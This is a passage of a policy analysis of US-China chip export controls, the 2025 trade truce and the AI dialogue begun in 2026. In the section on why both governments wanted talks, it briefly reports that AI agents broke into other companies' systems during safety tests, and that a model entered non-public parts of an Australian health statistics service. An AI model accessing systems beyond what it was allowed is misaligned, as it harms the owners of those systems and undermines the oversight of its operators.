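On 11 August Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 chips in China. Fortune (2025) reported that he had wanted 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bargained him down. In OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025), Trump said he had asked for the money "because I'm giving you a release". He also called the H20 "obsolete".

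This is hard to reconcile with the national security case for restricting the H20 in April. There was little reason to restrict the chip if it was obsolete, and a payment to the US Treasury did not reduce any danger it posed in a Chinese supercomputer. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) called the arrangement "legally questionable". The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law of 2018 bars the government from charging fees for licence applications.

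BIS granted some H20 licences in August, but Nvidia said at the end of the month that it had not yet shipped anything under them, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*. The government had not published a regulation on the 15 percent payment, and Nvidia warned investors that a demand for the money could lead to lawsuits, Fortune reported.

### Beijing discourages its own buyers

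On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways to track the chip or switch it off remotely. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors, according to Fortune (2025). Lawmakers had proposed such tracking, but the regulator published no evidence that the H20 already contained such a function.

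According to press reports in August and September, Chinese officials were pressing companies to justify H20 purchases and had told large internet firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. On 15 September China's market regulator, which had opened an investigation into Nvidia after the American rules of December 2024, announced a preliminary finding that the company had broken antitrust law. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to 26 October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April.

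Beijing had several possible reasons. It wanted customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, had reason to distrust a supplier that Washington could cut off again, and could use a show of indifference in trade talks. Chinese officials may also have resented Howard Lutnick's remark that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

Whatever Beijing's reasons, the United States could hardly obtain Chinese commitments on AI risk by offering H20s if Beijing was telling its companies not to buy them. This weakened the case for trading chips for safety. China might still have found better chips attractive, and its response to the H20 was poor evidence on that question.

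### Subsidiaries and rare earths

On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed organisations. Until then, a listing covered an organisation's branches but not its legally separate companies, unless BIS listed those too. BIS complained in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that listed organisations could get around this by creating new companies, which it then had to add one at a time.

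The new rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, applied to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations. Holdings counted together, so a business owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another fell under the restrictions. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and could be liable even for an honest mistake.

The Affiliates Rule did not change the performance thresholds for chips, but it reached far beyond the chip industry. It covered 20,000 Chinese firms, according to the headline of Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025).

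Ten days later China announced an expansion of its own export controls. It issued six notices on rare earths, batteries, superhard materials and related technology, and put 14 foreign organisations on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets and in chipmaking, and China refines most of the world's supply.

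The notice that mattered most for AI was China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required foreign companies to obtain Beijing's permission before exporting certain magnets and chipmaking materials from one foreign country to another, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. For a magnet worth $1,000, one dollar's worth was enough. The ministry would in principle refuse foreign military users, and it would decide case by case on exports for:

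- making or developing logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- making the equipment and materials for such chips;
- research on AI with potential military uses.

China had borrowed much from American practice. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* described China's technical thresholds as almost identical to BIS's, although the American memory threshold of 2022 was stricter, at 128 layers. Mayer Brown (2025) noted that China applied a 50 percent ownership test like the one in the Affiliates Rule. Chinese diplomats had for years accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, but the Ministry of Commerce now cited national security to claim a say over chips and AI research in other countries.

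The timing and the ownership test suggest that Beijing was retaliating for the Affiliates Rule. It had probably prepared much of the package earlier and waited for an occasion, since officials could not easily have written six technical notices in ten days. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

### The Busan truce

Trade negotiators settled the main terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the deal when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Each government agreed to suspend its newest controls for a year.

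| Measure | Suspended from | Original end of suspension | Later extended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's notices of 9 October | 7 November 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 9 November 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule and provided for its automatic return unless the suspension is extended. Beijing suspended its October notices through the Ministry of Commerce's one-sentence *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). Two days later, it also suspended the mineral ban it had imposed in December 2024, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025).

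Both governments extended the arrangement in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes it as an exchange of the Affiliates Rule for rare earths, and Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports China's matching extension.

The two sides described the deal differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". It also said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations*, from China's Ministry of Commerce, promised only to suspend the October measures and referred vaguely to handling "individual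 cases" involving companies.

The narrower Chinese version has proved more accurate on minerals. A year later, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still required licences and banned exports to American military users.

Neither government's account of the deal mentions the chip thresholds or the H20. Trump told reporters after the Busan meeting that he and Xi had talked about chips, but not about Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. The deal therefore left the main chip controls unchanged. But Washington had given up an export control, at least temporarily, in the kind of bargain that American officials had ruled out before the Geneva talks.

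The nuclear statement in Lima had brought no relief from the controls, whereas the United States agreed to suspend a rule within three weeks of China's new restrictions on rare earths. The comparison is rough because Biden and Trump had different policies, but it gave Chinese officials a reason to expect more from pressure over minerals than from cooperation on AI.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. He said he had told Xi, who had responded positively. Blackwell chips remained barred from sale to China.

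The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. It can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications, and almost seven times the H20's score. The H200 also has more and faster memory.

Trump did not say that China had promised anything in exchange. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia. Pakistan Today reported that members of Congress had just kept a measure limiting such sales out of a defence bill. Days before the announcement, Huang said he did not know whether China would accept the H200, but that "We can't degrade chips that we sell to China; they won't accept that." AMD already had licences for some MI308 chips and was ready to pay the 15 percent, but a Chinese Foreign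 Ministry spokesman would not say whether China wanted the chips.

The announcement did not itself amend the export rules. BIS set out the conditions for licences in January 2026.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

China's multilateral work on AI continued through all of this. On 26 August the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the two bodies that China had supported at the Paris summit and in its Shanghai plan:

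- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as representatives of governments. It produces a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without recommending particular policies.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and others. The Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

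Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can set binding rules. They suited China's long-standing preference for the UN. The panel also gave Chinese scientists a recognised role in assessing AI risks, which they lacked in the network of safety institutes. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members, including two Chinese experts, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

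The difference between the two governments was plain at the Security Council on 24 September, when South Korea chaired a debate on AI and international security. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, said that AI should stay under human control and that the UN should have the central role in governing it. He also opposed unilateralism and protectionism and called for a fair and non-discriminatory environment for technology, repeating the clause in China's 2024 resolution that Chinese officials had been using against American restrictions.

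Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same meeting that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China's speech contained little new, and much of it resembled what its ambassador had told the Council in July 2023. The American position had changed most, since in 2024 the United States had led the General Assembly's first AI resolution.

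### Framework 2.0 and the cooperation organisation

On 15 September the standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It contained a new method for grading risk, as well as the warnings about extreme risks that Sheehan and Singer noted. The grade depends on what people use an AI system for, how capable it is and how widely they use it. A highly capable model that helps run a power grid would therefore need stricter safeguards than a small chatbot in a shop. The framework is voluntary, and Chinese regulators and standards writers have to turn its ideas into specific requirements.

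The agency behind the framework had also summoned Nvidia six weeks earlier. The framework and the summons both concerned *anquan*, a word that covers safety and security. The first version of the framework, in 2024, had listed foreign export restrictions among the risks to AI because they could cut off the supply of chips. Beijing could therefore regard reducing its dependence on Nvidia as part of AI safety in this broad sense, although American officials would probably not have used the term that way.

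On 1 November, two days after the Busan meeting, when Trump had already left South Korea, Xi urged leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit to support the World AI Cooperation Organization. LexisNexis' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* reports that these were his first comments on the proposal. He said the organisation could set rules and increase cooperation, making AI a "public good for the international community".

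Xi's personal support raised the status of Premier Li Qiang's July proposal for the organisation but did little to clarify how it would reduce AI risks. The Chinese readout of Xi's meeting with Trump does not mention the organisation.

### Did the two governments discuss AI risk?

In Busan, Xi named AI as one of several areas with "good potential" for joint work, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025). He also said the responsible departments should strengthen dialogue. The ministry did not use the word "risk" or "safety" about AI, and it did not include AI in its list of what the presidents agreed. The White House fact sheet does not mention AI, but it deals mainly with trade, so the omission is weak evidence about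 what the presidents discussed.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 article in Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina, stated that the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since their 2024 dialogue. That rules out a working channel like the one that met in Geneva, but not a private remark between presidents or diplomats.

The governments had several opportunities to set one up. Their trade teams met in Madrid in September and Kuala Lumpur in October, and the presidents spoke again by phone on 24 November. In early December Vice Premier He Lifeng held a video call with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Pakistan Today's account of that call covers the Busan terms and other economic concerns, but not AI risk.

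The two governments were likely silent on AI risk because neither made it a priority. Anger over chips is a poor explanation, since they were meeting about chips and minerals anyway. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the Biden-era dialogue, and Xi's remark in Busan was at most a mild invitation. No public record shows that Washington proposed AI talks in these months and Beijing refused. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official dialogue on AI.

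## 2026: direct AI talks resume as chip rules tighten again

In 2026 the Chinese and US governments held official talks on AI for the first time in more than two years. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met in Beijing in May, and their officials met in New York in September. Days later, in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US Commerce Department issued new chip rules on 16 November, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen.

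| Date in 2026 | AI talks | Chips and trade |
|---|---|---|
| January | | BIS sets conditions for H200 licences |
| 13–15 May | Trump and Xi agree to start government talks | Reports that about ten Chinese companies may buy H200s |
| 5 August | | China announces countermeasures to US restrictions |
| 20 September | First exchange, in New York | |
| 23–25 September | Dialogue and incident channel agreed in Washington | |
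| 16 November | | New rule on remote access and on exports to five countries |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |
| 24 November | | China extends the suspension of its mineral ban |
| 27 November | Reported date of the next round | |

China also took part in two multilateral meetings in February. The first was a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, which followed earlier ones in The Hague and Seoul. About 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, but China and the United States did not. China had declined the Seoul text too, so the American refusal was the bigger change. Later that month, both governments supported the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit. That declaration dealt mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits.

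### What the presidents agreed in Beijing

China's foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to start government talks, but it did not say what the talks would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in an interview quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina, but they began after eighteen weeks.

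Rivals can easily discuss keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, since neither has to restrain its own army. Bessent's other remarks were less likely to appeal to Beijing. He said the United States could discuss AI with China because the United States was in the lead, and that it wanted to put "U.S. values" into AI models and spread them around the world. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the summit that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules defined by the United States alone. She wanted both sides to share incident reports and methods of testing models on equal terms.

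### Why both governments wanted talks

The Trump administration had shown little interest in such talks in 2025. Its view seems to have changed in the spring of 2026, when Bessent told Fox Business that there had been "a step change in the power of one large language model" the previous month. He almost certainly meant Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

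A software flaw that the maker doesn't know about gives attackers a way in until somebody fixes it. Finding one used to take skilled people a long time, which limited serious attacks mostly to governments and well-organised criminals. A model that finds such flaws quickly would give much smaller groups the same ability. Analysts cited by Fudan worried especially about criminals or terrorists disrupting the world's financial system, which helps explain a Treasury secretary's interest. Chinese and American companies run much of the same software, so both countries would be exposed.

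Chinese experts made a similar argument. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as evidence that AI capabilities were advancing fast. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Just before the summit, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI safety a shared challenge for China and the United States. In Geneva two years earlier, Chinese officials had reportedly dismissed such fears as academic.

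Over the summer, attention shifted from people misusing models to how the models themselves behaved. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests. The heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development of the most powerful models. The presidents had already agreed to talk, but these events gave the two governments a more concrete problem to discuss.

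Beijing probably had political reasons as well. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, according to *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Talks between "the two AI superpowers", as Bessent called them, also presented China as an equal.

### New York and Washington

In a further trade dispute, on 5 August China tightened export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six US organisations on its countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) described the measures as a response to a series of US restrictions on Chinese companies. The first meeting of the AI talks went ahead less than seven weeks later.

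The talks took place on the evening of 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the German broadcaster DW. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, took part for the US side. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

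Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Beijing had therefore accepted the American proposal in principle within days. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had already listed communication about AI incidents among the narrow areas where cooperation was realistic.

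Xiao had also warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. OpenAI has disclosed a case that shows how this might happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a model had done the same to a Chinese government system, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether the US government was behind it. A prompt message from Washington could help if they believed it.

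EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the two governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argued that without shared criteria for reporting and a common understanding of how to respond, the two countries could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

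China calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for advanced AI. Bessent wanted the November round to cover testing advanced systems before release and keeping people in charge of important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject.

### Why trade officials are in charge

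China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The meeting was part of the eighth round, which also covered tariffs and extending the trade truce.

Neither government has explained this arrangement, but there are practical reasons for it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* noted that Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China. His usual counterpart is He Lifeng, and their teams already met regularly and had discussed AI before the May summit. David Sacks, the White House's senior AI adviser, had moved to a part-time advisory role in March, which left no obvious alternative to Bessent.

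The arrangement has raised the rank of the talks. A vice premier now leads for China, whereas the head of a foreign ministry department led in Geneva in 2024. China's commerce ministry, which was not on the published list in Geneva, now speaks publicly about the talks. In principle, trade officials can also offer more than diplomats can.

The AI talks could suffer if the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, breaks down. Trade negotiators also know little about how to test an AI model, and Americans had complained that China sent generalists to Geneva. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, still described the November round as the first dialogue on AI safety issues, which suggests that the September meeting was mainly about setting up the talks.

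### H200 licences and few sales

While the two governments arranged these talks, American companies could legally sell China a much better chip than before. Trump had promised in December to allow sales of the H200, and in January BIS set the conditions for licensing them. The US government would receive part of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing before going to China.

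During the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 H200s. By comparison, Biden's abandoned framework of January 2025 would have let most countries import about 50,000 chips of similar processing power over three years. But Fudan noted that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s by 25 May.

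Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan objected that he was ignoring the American conditions, which had added to Chinese fears that somebody might tamper with the chips in transit. Both explanations are probably partly right. Beijing was already discouraging H20 purchases in 2025, before any such testing requirement existed, so the conditions can't be the only reason for its reluctance. But a regulator that had already accused Nvidia of building "backdoors" into its chips was unlikely to welcome a compulsory stop in the United States. Chinese companies also had more alternatives by then, since domestic AI chips made up over 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025.

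Sales remained weak in the autumn. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Three days later Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and there was a "paucity of orders".

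Chinese companies may still have lacked computing power despite low demand for the H200. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres abroad and get another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

### The rule of 16 November

A company in Beijing can use Nvidia's chips without bringing them into China by renting them abroad. It can send its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. The data centre's owner need not be Chinese. The October 2023 rule covered chips that Chinese-owned companies bought abroad, but not chips they rented.

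The new rule, called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, has two main parts, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026):

- **Remote access.** Data centres anywhere in the world need a US licence to provide large volumes of computing power from advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo.
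- **Exports to five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will go on to China.

BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The remote access part could affect Chinese developers more than the H200 licences did, because it restricts a source of computing power that they were actually using. Much depends on enforcement, since a foreign data centre would have to find out who owns its customers, and BIS would have to check.

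American politics strongly influenced the timing. The Republican Party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, which encouraged critics of China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's leading opponent of chip controls, had resigned in early November after the press revealed his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling. Nvidia brought him back later that month after Trump lobbied for his return.

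Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. Bessent's department was therefore tightening chip controls while he prepared AI talks with He Lifeng. Washington did not publicly offer to soften the rule in return for Chinese promises on AI risk.

### From the rule to the Shenzhen meeting

China's commerce ministry responded the next day. It accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also asked Washington to return to consultation. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion". Neither ministry announced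 a countermeasure or said that the AI dialogue was in danger.

Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, so cancelling his talks with Trump would have been awkward, but he didn't have to raise AI safety. According to Xinhua's readout, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

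Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC on 20 November, after returning to Washington.

| | Bessent | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The presidents agreed | Xi said the two countries should do this |
| Subject | Military decisions | AI in general |
| Standard | Humans "always be involved"; no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI remains under human control |

The two accounts are compatible. The Chinese sentence is broad enough to include weapons, and China had been calling for human control of military AI since 2021. But Xinhua's sentence records a proposal by Xi, not an agreement between the two presidents. VOA reported that no written statement released after the meeting included the understanding Bessent described.

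A text would have helped, because Bessent described the understanding in different ways. First he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. Suppose a general orders an attack with a hundred drones that choose their own targets. This meets the second version, because a person launched the operation, but the first might require someone to approve each target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

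After the Lima meeting, both governments published nearly the same sentence on nuclear launch decisions. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written joint declaration that day that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The declaration repeated an old formula, whereas a new statement on military AI would have needed negotiation. Neither the US nor China had endorsed the A Coruña declaration in February, and both may have preferred to avoid detail.

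### Retaliation and the November round

After Shenzhen, officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the AI dialogue as due that month. Caixin also reported that day that Washington had added Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Nvidia affair, and other South-East Asian firms to its export blacklist. One of them had links to Alibaba.

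Also on 24 November, China extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States by two months. If Beijing had wanted to retaliate for the chip rule, it could have let the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was "having some patience" and recognised that American agencies had different practices, but that it might still act. A Chinese airline also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

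On 30 November China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, citing national security. The controls are weak evidence of retaliation over chips, because they apply to buyers in every country and came five days after Washington announced a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* does not describe them as a response to the chip rule. On 1 December the commerce ministry again criticised the limits on remote access, saying they were meant to suppress China's AI development, but it announced no countermeasure to them. In December 2024, by contrast, China banned mineral exports one day after new chip rules.

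A Taiwanese newspaper report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that both sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it as part of their trade consultations. As of 4 December, there was no known report that the meeting had taken place or that either side had cancelled it.

The talks may have taken place privately or been delayed by the tariff dispute. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, which gave officials another reason to wait. If Beijing had refused to attend because of the chip rule, it would probably have said so, as it did over the arms control talks in 2024. Such a refusal would be the clearest sign since 2022 that chip controls had stopped China from discussing AI risk with Washington.

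## How Chinese statements described the controls

Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions throughout these years, but their wording varied with the occasion. Sometimes they accused the United States directly, and sometimes they objected to "exclusive groups" or said only that every country has an equal right to develop AI. Comparing the texts helps to show whether their language hardened as the United States tightened the controls, and whether they left out the complaint when they wanted other governments' support.

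### A scale for the complaint

The table below grades twelve texts, from the ethics paper of November 2022 to the Foreign Ministry's announcement of the results of the Washington summit in September 2026. There are four grades:

- No reference: Chinese officials do not mention restrictions on technology.
- Principle: they claim an equal right to develop AI or ask for fewer barriers, without objecting to anyone's conduct.
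- Unnamed practice: they object to something governments do, such as forming exclusive groups or imposing unilateral coercive measures, but don't say which government does it.
- US named: they name the United States as the country responsible.

The most direct sentence decides the grade.

| Date | Text | Type | Grade | Deciding words in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Ethics paper | Written by China | Unnamed practice | "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction" |
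| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Written by China | Unnamed practice | "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" |
| November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui's speech at Bletchley | Written by China | Principle | "equal rights to develop and use AI" |
| November 2023 | Woodside readout | Bilateral | US named | "U.S. actions against China regarding export control" |
| May 2024 | Geneva readout | Bilateral | US named | "the U.S. restrictions and repression" |
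| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | Conference text | Principle | A call to avoid technical barriers |
| September 2024 | Capacity-building plan | Written by China | No reference | None |
| November 2024 | Lima, first readout | Bilateral | Unnamed practice | "Small yard, high fences" |
| November 2024 | Lima, spokesperson's overview | Bilateral | US named | "The US should not overstretch the national security concept" |
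| July 2025 | Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai | Written by China | Unnamed practice | AI as an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Written by China | Principle | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| September 2026 | Announcement of the Washington summit results | Bilateral | No reference | None |

The two Shanghai texts that mention barriers count as statements of principle because neither text identifies a government as the cause, and incompatible standards or high prices can also create barriers. Li's speech was more pointed than the plan he announced. He complained of a chip shortage and warned against a few countries keeping AI to themselves, though International Intrigue's *Ready, set, code* noted that he did not directly mention the United States.

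Similarly, the capacity-building plan contains no complaint, but when Wang Yi presented it in New York, he urged governments not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate". Grading his speech instead of the plan would change the table's entry from "no reference" to "unnamed practice".

### A hard case from Lima

The two Lima texts are the hardest to grade. In its first readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported Xi Jinping as saying that "all countries" need to safeguard their security but "should not overstretch the national security concept" or use it as a pretext to contain others. The ministry criticised the United States by name elsewhere in the readout, over Taiwan for example, but did not name it as the country restricting technology. On a strict reading of the scale, this counts as an unnamed practice.

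In his opening remarks to Joe Biden, Xi Jinping said that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should do. Jake Sullivan had used the phrase to describe American policy, so anyone who recognised it knew that Xi meant the United States. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) called the remark "a direct reference to the export control policy".

Less than four hours after the first readout, the ministry published its spokesperson's overview of the meeting. The sentence on national security now began "The US should not" and appeared in a paragraph on "US suppression" of China's trade and technology. Beijing's position had presumably not changed in that time. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described Xi's remarks on "small yard, high fence" policies as close to standard talking points, so the ministry may not have attached much importance to the sentence's grammatical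 subject.

If using a well-known slogan counted as naming the slogan's author, the first Lima readout would move up a grade. All the bilateral texts from the Biden years would then count as naming the United States.

### Audience matters more than date

China named the United States only in readouts of meetings with American officials. In statements for wider audiences, it described a practice without naming the country responsible.

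Late 2023 provides the best comparison because China issued three of the texts to different audiences within about four weeks. All three followed the same American chip rule, and the controls did not change between them. On 18 October, Xi's Initiative opposed coercive measures without attributing them to any country. On 1 November, Wu spoke at Bletchley only of equal rights. On 15 November, at Woodside, Xi told Biden that American export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

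Wu's speech followed the Initiative closely, but he may have left out its objections. The relevant paragraph of the Initiative begins with mutual respect, equal rights to develop AI and sharing the technology on open-source terms. It then has one sentence opposing exclusive groups and another opposing monopolies and coercive measures. Reuters quoted Wu on the first three subjects, in nearly the same words, but not on the last two. Xinhua's account of what the Chinese delegation said at the summit did not mention a complaint about restrictions either, though a Chinese state news agency would have had little reason to hide one.

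Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst whom Henshall and Gordon interviewed, took Wu's line about equal rights as an allusion to the chip controls. That is plausible, since the Initiative put equal rights and the complaint side by side. But a delegate from a country with no AI industry could have said the same thing, so the line counts as a principle on the scale.

Wu's ministry used stronger language at a later World AI Conference in Shanghai. The science minister, Yin Hejun, told a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations that technological monopolies were a major challenge for AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. China was the host, and many of the guests had their own complaints about access to technology.

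The complaint is even weaker in texts that China negotiated with other governments. The Bletchley Declaration does not include it. China's UN resolution on capacity building calls only for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Eight months before the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Xi asked the United States at Woodside to lift its sanctions and provide "an equal, fair and nondiscriminatory environment for Chinese businesses", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

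The similarity is further evidence that Chinese diplomats had American restrictions in mind when they drafted the clause, but not proof, because they also used the phrase in other settings. In China's submission to the UN on the Global Digital Compact, for example, they asked for an "open, inclusive, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment for digital development in general.

The Ministry of Commerce has been the most consistent in naming the United States. It did so in its complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, its condemnation of the worldwide licensing framework in January 2025 and its response to the rule on remote access in November 2026. It was responding to particular American measures and did not need other countries to sign its statements. Its protests show that Beijing objected to each rule, but they are weak evidence of how Chinese diplomats intended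 to behave in talks on AI risk.

### Did the language harden over time?

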